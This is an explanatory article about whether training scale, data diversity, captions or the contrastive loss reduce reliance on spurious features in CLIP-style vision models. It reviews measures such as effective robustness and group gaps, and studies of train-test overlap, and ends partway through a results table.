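# Do Scale and Data Diversity Reduce Spurious Features in Foundation Models?

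## What is a spurious feature, and how is reliance on it measured?

A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the correct answer in a model's training data but does not make that answer correct. The usual example is grass behind a cow. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, gave to three photographs of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described the water and the shore and included no animal. For another seaside photograph, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

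If nearly every cow in the training images stands on grass, a model can identify nearly all of them by detecting grass, and training does not push it to learn other features. Relying on grass can also cause false detections. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a network might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Developers train a foundation model once on very large, varied data and then reuse it for many tasks. The hope is that hundreds of millions of web images contain enough cows on beaches, in trucks and in barns that relying on grass no longer helps a model recognize cows. This has to be tested, and the answer may differ between backgrounds and other features, such as words written in the picture.

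In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine learning researchers mostly don't use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the field's papers in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found that very few relied on causal theory. Researchers instead call a cue spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it (error consistency, which compares the mistakes of models and people, reflects this concern), or because it does harm. Often all of these reasons apply at once, as with a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token technicians place on the patient before an X-ray.

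A background can be informative in one picture and misleading in another. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, point out that the owners standing next to a dog may be the best evidence of which dog it is, while snow around a cheetah in South Africa, where it occasionally snows, suggests a snow leopard. A workable test is to imagine changing the background and ask whether the correct label would change, as it would not for a cow if the grass around it were replaced with sand.

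Where the correlation comes from also matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that hold in the world, such as waterbirds appearing near water, from those that data collection introduces, such as a signature that happens to appear in images of one kind of bird. Adding images from more sources would probably weaken the correlation with the signature, but it may not weaken the correlation with water, since waterbirds really do live there.

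A model that gets the right answer by using a spurious feature shows the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection. To recognise horses, a neural network relied on the horse and rider, while an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, relied mainly on a source tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the tag was cut out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the tag was pasted onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because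 the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures.

### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

Most of the evidence on scale concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The name now also covers models that others have trained the same way.

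CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original) and computes the cosine similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j. That makes about a billion combinations, of which only the N true pairs are correct. The contrastive loss pulls the true pairs together and pushes the rest apart. For pair i it has two halves:

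image to text: −log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) )

text to image: −log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,i)/τ) )

The loss for the batch is the mean of the two halves, averaged over all N pairs. Each fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true partner among all the candidates. The temperature τ, which is learned during training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. If the true caption has similarity 0.30 and the only other caption has 0.20, then at τ = 0.07, the starting value, the true caption gets a probability of about 0.81 and the loss is about 0.21. At τ = 0.01, the same difference gives the true caption a probability of nearly 1.

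This loss does not refer to objects. The model can match a picture of cows above a village to its caption by the pasture as well as by the cows, provided few other captions in the batch mention pasture. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that CLIP amplifies features of written text and faces because they help to match images with captions.

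Zero-shot classification uses the same matching without further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The prediction for an image I is the class c that maximises the similarity sim(I, template(c)) (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

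The wording of the prompt affects accuracy, which makes errors harder to interpret. The template alone added 1.3 points over the bare class name, and combining 80 templates added another 3.5. ImageNet also has two classes called "crane", one a bird and one a machine, so some errors come from the label rather than the picture. A linear probe avoids prompts by keeping the image encoder fixed and training a linear classifier on its vectors with labelled examples.

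### What "scale" can mean

People who say that a model is bigger may mean any of four things:

- the number of images in the training data;
- the diversity of those images, meaning how varied the mix is;
- the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network;
- the patch size, which is the side, in pixels, of the squares into which a vision transformer cuts an image, or the closely related image resolution.

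Depending on patch size and image resolution, a small object or word may fill several patches in one model and share a patch with its surroundings in another. A 224×224 image has 49 patches at patch size 32, 196 at 16 and 256 at 14. A 336×336 image has 576 at patch size 14.

The original CLIP series often changes several variables at once. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 changes the patch size and little else, but going on to ViT-L/14 both adds parameters and shrinks the patches. In the ResNets, the convolutional networks in the same series, Radford and colleagues split additional compute equally between width, depth and resolution, because earlier work had found that this gives better accuracy than putting it all into one. Varying each factor separately would also have taken far more compute, and the largest ResNet alone took 18 days to train on 592 GPUs.

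All these models were trained on the same 400 million pairs, so comparisons within the series can show the effects of architecture but not of data. Comparisons between data sets are also difficult, because sets that differ in size usually differ in how their images were chosen. Radford and colleagues cut YFCC100M, a public set of 100 million photos, to 15 million by keeping only images with English natural-language text. For their own set, they searched for 500,000 queries and capped each at 20,000 pairs. Both choices affect the mix of images as well as the number. Drawing a random subset changes only the number, but developers who release models have little reason to train on less data than they have.

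### Effective robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is tested on. A model that relies on a cue should lose accuracy when the cue stops being reliable, so the drop in accuracy under a shift is a natural measure of reliance. But the drop depends on how accurate the model was before the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, even though it lost 14 percentage points and the first lost only 5.

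Their solution starts from a regularity. Across 78 standard ImageNet models, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicts accuracy on the shifted set almost perfectly. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the baseline. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes computing β by applying the logit function, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), to both accuracies of each reference model and fitting a straight line to the results.

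ImageNetV2 is a second test set, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and people do about equally well on both. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) reports that a typical ImageNet model loses 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses 6. If both models score 75% on ImageNet, the baseline is β(75%) = 63%, CLIP scores 69% on ImageNetV2, and ρ = 69 − 63 = 6 points.

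Subtracting one drop from the other works only because both models start at 75%. If, for illustration, the fitted line had a slope of one on the logit scale, a standard model at 90% would score about 84% on ImageNetV2. A 6-point drop would then be normal at that level, and ρ would be close to zero.

The measure already separates "more images" from "more robust". Among the models of Taori and colleagues, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. (Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's much larger gain to its training distribution, the mix of data it learned from.)

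However, ρ measures reliance on spurious features only indirectly. ImageNetV2 was not built around any particular cue, so CLIP's 6 points don't measure its reliance on grass. If a cue still predicts the label after the shift, ρ doesn't reveal a model's reliance on it. For example, if cows stand on grass in the web images, in ImageNet and in ImageNetV2, a grass detector does well on all three. Radford and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data.

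The baseline is another weak point. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the standard version of ρ uses a single in-distribution test set. ImageNet is in-distribution for the reference models but not for CLIP, so equal ImageNet accuracy may not mean the same thing for both. A positive ρ also doesn't guarantee a better model. Taori and colleagues found that training against adversarial perturbations (tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors) gave an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, but ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same models trained without the perturbations.

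### The group gap

Measuring a model's reliance on a particular cue, such as grass, requires comparing its accuracy on images with and without that cue. The group gap is the fall in accuracy from images with the usual cue to images where it is missing or misleading. To measure this gap, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, which makes four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 tuned on this set classified practically every training image correctly, including those with unusual backgrounds, but on test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

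OpenAI's CLIP also has an accuracy gap between backgrounds on Waterbirds, despite its 400 million training pairs. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it classifies waterbirds with 88.3% accuracy over water and 70.1% over land, a gap of 18.2 points. The gap for landbirds is 8.6 points.

Pasting an object onto a new background can itself lower a model's accuracy. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and put them on plain or noisy backgrounds, and accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points across models. They warn that scaling and inserting objects, and the artifacts left behind, may lower accuracy on composite images even when object and background match. A pasted cow on sand should therefore be compared with a pasted cow on grass, not with the original photograph.

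Natural photographs avoid the pasting but give up control. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as sorting photographs of 45 kinds of animal into common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP models do markedly worse on the uncommon ones. The background does not seem to explain the whole gap, since *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that it stayed at around 10 and 6 points for two large CLIP models after the researchers masked out the background. Animals in unusual places are apparently often photographed in unusual ways too, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the CounterAnimal gap to viewpoint, the animal's size in the frame and confusion between similar species.

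Even with better photographs, measuring a group gap also requires someone to think of the cue first and label the groups by it. Nobody could have computed a group gap for the source tag until Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed it.

### Attribution

Attribution methods trace a prediction back to the parts of the image that produced it. One way to do this is masking, which means covering a region, running the model again and recording how much the score changes. *Concept Regions Matter* masks clusters of semantically related pixels. If covering the grass lowers the score for "cow" more than covering the animal does, the model appears to rely more on the background than on the cow. However, part of the change may come from the mask itself, since a partly covered image is unusual input.

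The alternative is to trace the score backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, passes the output back layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score. Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension, BiLRP, which explains why a model represents two images as similar by assigning the similarity to pairs of regions, one from each image. That suits CLIP, whose output is a vector rather than a class.

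The resulting heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but a person still has to interpret it. Relevance on a cow's flank could come from its outline, its colour or the texture of its hide. People can also miss spurious features. In the PASCAL VOC study, the neural network handled horses properly but recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after an algorithm grouped the heatmaps by similarity. *From What to How* (2025) similarly uses software to flag internal components of CLIP that contribute unexpectedly strongly to confident predictions, which people then inspect. This procedure found more than 220 failure cases.

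A heatmap can suggest that a model relies on a spurious feature, and an intervention can test whether it does. Kauffmann and colleagues traced CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner. They then trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and its accuracy was 85.0%. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every picture, so that the logo no longer indicated the class. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0% with the logos still in place.

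## Does CLIP's robustness come from its data, its captions or its loss?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways at once, so its high effective robustness could have several causes. Fang and colleagues tested five:

- the number of training images;
- the training distribution;
- the captions that CLIP learns from instead of class labels;
- the written prompts that it uses for zero-shot classification;
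- the contrastive loss.

They concluded that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's advantage. Later experiments mostly support the view that data matter most for effective robustness, but they don't show that a more varied mix of data is always better. Work on particular spurious features suggests that the learning method matters too.

### Captions or labels on the same images

Comparing captions with labels requires images that have both. Fang and colleagues built such a set, ImageNet-Captions, from the many ImageNet images that came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Using an older release of ImageNet that lists each image's web address, they kept the Flickr addresses for the standard 1,000 classes and retrieved the text that the photographers had written. They dropped images that were not in the standard training set or whose text contained profanity. This left 463,622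 images, each with an ImageNet label as well as a title, description or tags. The text contains the class name for 94% of these images.

They then trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the captions, and the same image encoder with an ordinary classification layer on the labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%, so directly comparing their accuracies on shifted test sets would be misleading. Both models fall on roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither is nearly as robust as OpenAI's models.

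The appendix allows a more direct check, because it also lists label-trained models that used only part of the set. The one trained on 30% of the images has about the same ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained model:

| Test set | Captions, all images | Labels, 30% of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 10.9% | 10.8% |
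| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| ObjectNet (objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | 9.1% | 6.0% |

Captions have a visible advantage only on ObjectNet. Slightly higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain it, since a label-trained model with 33.8% accuracy on ImageNet still gets only 7.9% on ObjectNet. But these accuracies are so low that the difference is weak evidence that captions help with unusual backgrounds.

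ImageNet-Captions has only 463,622 captions, which may be too few to learn much from language. Fang and colleagues therefore took OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million pairs, and trained a new image encoder to match it on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy rose to 35.6%, or 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness didn't improve. This suggests that a well-trained text encoder isn't enough to make an image encoder robust if the images still come from ImageNet. The 400 million captions may still have helped OpenAI's own image encoder become robust during training.

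The captions also contain a lot of text unrelated to the object. When each caption was replaced with a sentence like "A photo of a {label}.", the contrastively trained model reached 50.5% accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. So most of the accuracy gap between training on captions and training on labels probably comes from the captions' content rather than the training method.

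### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Prompts affect zero-shot accuracy, so they might also affect robustness. Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They used the original templates, the class name alone, or the class name surrounded by random words, and varied the source of the class names, the number of templates (from 1 to 80) and the number of synonyms.

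Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by substantially reducing accuracy. Blending CLIP's predictions with those of a random classifier had the same effect. Random guesses are equally inaccurate on the standard and shifted tests, so adding them narrows the accuracy gap between the two without improving the model.

To test the contrastive loss, the team examined networks that others had trained on ImageNet with methods such as SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. These methods use no captions and typically train a network to represent two altered versions of the same photograph similarly. Although the methods differ greatly, the networks showed little or no effective robustness.

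MAE, a non-contrastive method that trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, is a partial exception. It was also trained on ImageNet and gave more effective robustness than the other methods, though much less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues call the cause an open question. The training method can therefore change effective robustness even when the images stay the same, but not by enough to explain CLIP's robustness.

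### Matching CLIP without a language model

The most direct evidence for the training distribution comes from YFCC-15M, the English-text part of YFCC100M, which consists of Flickr photos. CLIP models trained on it do have more effective robustness than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce this with as little language as possible:

1. They started from a vision transformer that had learned from the YFCC-15M images alone, using SimCLR.
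2. They searched the title and description of each image for the names of ImageNet classes and discarded any image that matched no class or several. This left 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the set.
3. They trained the network further on these images as an ordinary classifier.

The resulting labels are crude. One class has 280,351 images, another has one, and 47 classes have none. In an earlier version of the recipe, accuracy fell from 32.1% after one pass through the labelled images to 27.1% after five, which suggests the network was starting to learn the errors in the labels.

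Still, the final model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, which used the same type of image encoder and trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The gap on the shifted sets is about what we would expect from the gap on ImageNet, so the two models have similar effective robustness. A language model therefore doesn't seem necessary for robustness at this scale.

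The SimCLR experiment is less informative about the loss, since SimCLR uses a contrastive loss too. Together, the tests show that neither contrastive nor label training on ImageNet gives much robustness, but contrastive training on Flickr images does. They don't include a good model trained on Flickr images with labels only. An attempt to train one from scratch on the matched labels reached at most 5.7% on ImageNet, which is too low for a useful comparison. It therefore remained possible that web images produce robustness only in combination with a contrastive loss.

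The team also did not test the number of images at anything near CLIP's scale. They ruled out dataset size as the cause of CLIP's robustness mainly by citing earlier studies, including that of Taori and colleagues, which found that training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. That is good evidence about the effect of drawing more images from the same source, but applying it to 400 million images is an extrapolation.

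Even if a larger training set has no effect on effective robustness, it can still reduce errors under distribution shift, because accuracy under shift usually rises with standard accuracy. Fang and colleagues rule out training set size only as an explanation for CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy.

### Labels on web images

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* by restricting the problem to 100 ImageNet classes, which lets a model reach high accuracy with much less data. Their dataset, JANuS, combines ImageNet images with images of the same classes from OpenImages, LAION (a public set of image-caption pairs from the web) and YFCC. All the images have both captions and labels, though software assigned the labels for the LAION and YFCC images.

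"Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget" compared ResNet-50 models trained with CLIP's loss on image captions to ones trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, on class labels. CLIP's loss gave no more robustness than cross-entropy at any data size, and it gave less with larger training sets. The classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and as robust on the 100 classes tested as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. So neither captions nor a contrastive loss is necessary for this level of robustness.

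This doesn't mean that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million. The classifier only had to distinguish 100 classes, and the researchers had selected its images, partly by hand, to show those classes. CLIP's images came from across the web, and only a small fraction of them would show any of the 100 classes.

The results for the label-trained ResNet-50 also help to separate the number of images from the mix. The last column gives average accuracy on four shifted test sets:

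| Training images | Approximate number | Standard test | Shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, plus LAION | 480,000 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |

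Feuer and colleagues read this as evidence that more images make models more robust. But each time the dataset grew, its sources also changed. Between 240,000 and 1.2 million images, standard accuracy hardly moved while shifted accuracy rose by more than 14 points. Random subsampling doesn't usually produce this pattern, so the change in sources probably caused much of the gain. Full ImageNet, which has as many images as JANuS, gave higher standard accuracy but 15 points lower shifted accuracy. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because only about a tenth of the images in full ImageNet show the 100 tested classes.

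Feuer and colleagues also object to the claim that the training distribution is almost the only cause. In their experiments, a small vision transformer averaged 25.6% on the shifted tests, while a ResNet-50 trained on the same 120,000 ImageNet images averaged 42.4%. However, the transformer was also much less accurate on the standard test (71.3% against 87.0%), and their main measure, plain accuracy on shifted data, rises whenever a model gets better overall. A more serious objection is that some recent architectures no longer follow the earlier linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy. If so, it is risky to project from models with 30% accuracy to models with 75%, as Fang and colleagues did.

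The evidence is limited above 400 million images. Feuer and colleagues compared more than 650 existing models and found hints that CLIP-style training may have an advantage at that scale. But the largest models trained with cross-entropy had seen half as many images as the largest CLIP-style ones, and no publicly released vision transformer had been trained with cross-entropy at that scale. Feuer and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that CLIP-style models transfer more robustly than SimCLR models if the pretraining set is large enough and the captions are descriptive and consistent. So captions may still help under conditions that the small experiments didn't reproduce.

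### Does mixing sources help?

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution, but they show only that Flickr images work better than ImageNet images. The two sets differ in many respects, and Fang's team didn't vary diversity separately. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) came closer to doing so in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on six public sources, with 5 to 15 million pairs from each, and then on mixtures of the sources.

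No source was best on every test, so a single robustness score for each data set would hide differences between tests. Models trained on pictures from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, Shutterstock, LAION and another set drawn from web pages at large were much better than the rest. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line.

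Mixing 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION gave robustness between that of 15 million pairs from YFCC and that of 15 million from LAION. Using all 30 million pairs gave practically the same line as the 15-million mixture, so doubling the number of images without changing the proportions didn't improve robustness. As the proportions changed, robustness moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

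Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the predictions of two models, one trained on each source. The averaged predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on both, so training on the two sources together doesn't seem to add any robustness beyond what averaging gives.

They explain this with a simple mathematical model. Each image is a vector, there are two classes, and the classes differ along some direction: θ in the training data, θ₁ in the standard test and θ₂ in the shifted test. Training recovers θ plus random noise. If one plots accuracy on a suitable scale (the probit, which is similar to the logit), models trained on the same data fall on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

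(cos(θ₂, θ) · s₂) / (cos(θ₁, θ) · s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how clearly the classes separate in each test. The closer the slope is to 1, the more robust the model. The number of training images affects a model's position along the line but cancels out of the slope.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are equal. Suppose also that source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the standard test and 0.4 with the shifted test, while source B has a cosine of 0.6 with both. The slope is then 0.5 for A and 1 for B. If the two sources have equally strong signals, a model trained on equal amounts of each learns the average of their directions, and its slope is (0.4 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.71. The mixture is more robust than A and less robust than B.

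This model explains the experiments neatly, but it assumes its conclusion about size. It assumes that the amount of data changes the noise but not the average direction, so the model can't represent features that a network could learn only from a very large data set.

The results on mixing are compatible with the gains in JANuS. Feuer and colleagues started from ImageNet, which gives the baseline level of robustness, so adding images from more robust sources should raise it. Adding YFCC to LAION dilutes LAION's advantage on ImageNet-R for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should test each source separately and take more from the better ones, rather than sample at random from everything. That advice works if developers know which shifts to expect. If they don't, a mixture is still a reasonable hedge, since each source was strong on different tests.

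Their models were small by current standards. They defend the extrapolation by citing the documentation of OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, where models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer are reported to lie on the same effective robustness line as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million. This also supports Fang and colleagues' claim about size, although it concerns the average robustness of whole models, not any single cue.

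### OpenAI's images against LAION's

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence at full scale in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They trained CLIP models on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION and compared them with OpenAI's models of the same architectures.

Two ViT-L/14 models were trained for equally long on 400 million image-caption pairs each. The one trained on OpenAI's data scored 75.5% on ImageNet, and the one trained on LAION scored 72.8%. The LAION model was much better at recognising makes of car (89.5% against 77.8%) but worse at reading house numbers (49.5% against 58.5%). A model trained for longer on 2 billion LAION pairs reached 75.3% on ImageNet. This model also scored 10 points higher than OpenAI's on a standard test of finding the right image for a caption.

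Cherti and colleagues summarise the effect of scale with a power law, E = βC^α, where E is the error rate and C is the total computation used in training. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for the LAION models, so ten times more computation cuts the error by about 31% and 22% respectively. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, α was −0.24 and −0.13, which gives cuts of about 42% and 26%. But the LAION models improved faster at matching images with captions.

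They attribute the difference to how the two sets were put together. OpenAI's search queries may have favoured the kinds of objects that ImageNet contains. LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard poorly matched image-text pairs, which may help on tests of image-caption matching. The team calls this a hypothesis because they couldn't train on OpenAI's private data. They found that changing the batch size made a difference of only 0.2 to 0.5%.

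The slopes are also not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's models differ only in architecture, while the LAION models also differ in number of training images and length of training. The comparison of two ViT-L/14 models, each trained on 400 million image-text pairs, is stronger evidence that the choice of images matters.

The benefit of more data also depends on training length. For the two smallest architectures, going from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs did not improve performance, or even reduced it, when training covered 3 or 13 billion samples (counting repeats). At 34 billion samples, the larger set clearly helped. Researchers who enlarge the data set but keep training short could wrongly conclude that the additional images are useless.

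### What the learning method adds

These studies all measure accuracy over whole test sets. Kauffmann and colleagues instead used BiLRP to examine individual cues, and found that the cues a model relies on depend on the learning method. Their study was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the team's research institute in Berlin.

In the preprint, they compare CLIP with two methods that learn from images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and with an ordinary supervised network. All four are ResNet-50s. They ran the truck test with inserted logos on each, as well as a similar test in which classifiers for 16 kinds of fish had to handle a class-balanced set of images that contained people:

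| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logos | Fish | Fish with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy because of the logos. SimCLR and Barlow Twins based the similarity of two garbage trucks on the trucks themselves. For pictures of fish, all three unsupervised models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, with CLIP focusing on faces.

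Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences to each method's training task. Words and faces in an image help CLIP match it to its caption, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph. A person in the middle of the picture often appears in both crops, so detecting the person is enough to match them.

They conclude that spurious features in unsupervised models come less from the data than from the learning method. The evidence that the method matters is better than the evidence that the data matters less. CLIP learned from OpenAI's web images. The weights for SimCLR and Barlow Twins came from VISSL, a public software library, and the methods section doesn't state which images they were trained on. The three models could therefore differ in their data as well as their method. The fish result is also weak evidence against CLIP. It lost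 2.7 points on images with people, but the supervised network lost 2.0, so much of CLIP's drop may reflect harder images.

Data and method are also hard to separate in principle. The contrastive loss trains CLIP to read logos only if captions tend to repeat the logos' text, because reading then helps match an image to its caption. Filtering may strengthen the effect. LAION's creators kept the pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as good matches, and if that model relied on written words, it would probably have favoured images that contain words from their captions.

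The medical example in the same study involves a third source of spurious features, the data used for the final task. The team trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology. All the positive scans came from one collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub scans as COVID-19. The similarity between positive scans came from text annotations in the images. PubMedCLIP made this text easy for the classifier to use, and the text helped predict the label because the positive and negative scans came mostly from different collections.

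Fang and colleagues mostly measured something different from Kauffmann and colleagues. Two models can have the same average accuracy on sketches, renditions and unusual viewpoints while one relies on written words and the other on people in the background. None of the shifted test sets adds misleading logos, so a model's reliance on logos would hardly affect its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues' finding that the loss contributes little to effective robustness would conflict with the other study only if it meant that the loss doesn't affect which spurious features a model learns, and their tests don't support that.

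A direct test would train CLIP and SimCLR on the same images and measure their reliance on the same cues. The two YFCC-15M models nearly allow this test, since both learned from the same Flickr pictures and reached similar accuracy. If adding a logo to the test images hurt the CLIP model much more than the SimCLR-based one, the difference would have to come from the captions, the loss or SimCLR's image cropping, rather than the choice of training images.

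## Is the robustness real, or do the tests resemble the training data?

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are hard for ImageNet classifiers because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. They may be much easier for a model trained on web images, which include many sketches, paintings and cartoons. CLIP may recognise a sketch of a dog just because it has seen many sketches of dogs.

Diverse training data can help in two ways. With coverage, the training data already contain the kind of image used in the test. With transfer, the model learns features that also work on kinds of images it has never seen. Both raise accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, but only transfer helps with images unlike anything on the web. Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution explains CLIP's robustness is compatible with either.

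Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how much test sets overlap with training data. They used a CLIP image encoder to turn images into vectors and counted two images as near duplicates if their vectors were less than 0.05 apart. Of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 had a near duplicate in LAION-400M and only 18 had one in ImageNet's training set. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 70 had a near duplicate in LAION-400M and 1,336 had one in ImageNet's training set.

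A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 69% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained an almost identical picture, but only 35% when even the closest LAION picture was quite different. This doesn't prove the overlap causes the high accuracy, since unusual sketches may also be harder to recognise. The team therefore removed the closest matches and trained CLIP again.

### Removing the closest matches

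The aim was to make LAION as dissimilar to each test as ImageNet is:

1. They started from LAION-200M, the 200 million pairs left after removing duplicates and very similar images from LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
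4. They trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model from scratch on the remaining pairs.

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. The team would then delete all LAION pictures with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6. They did this for six tests, including ImageNet itself, both separately and together:

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
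| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Pruned against all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

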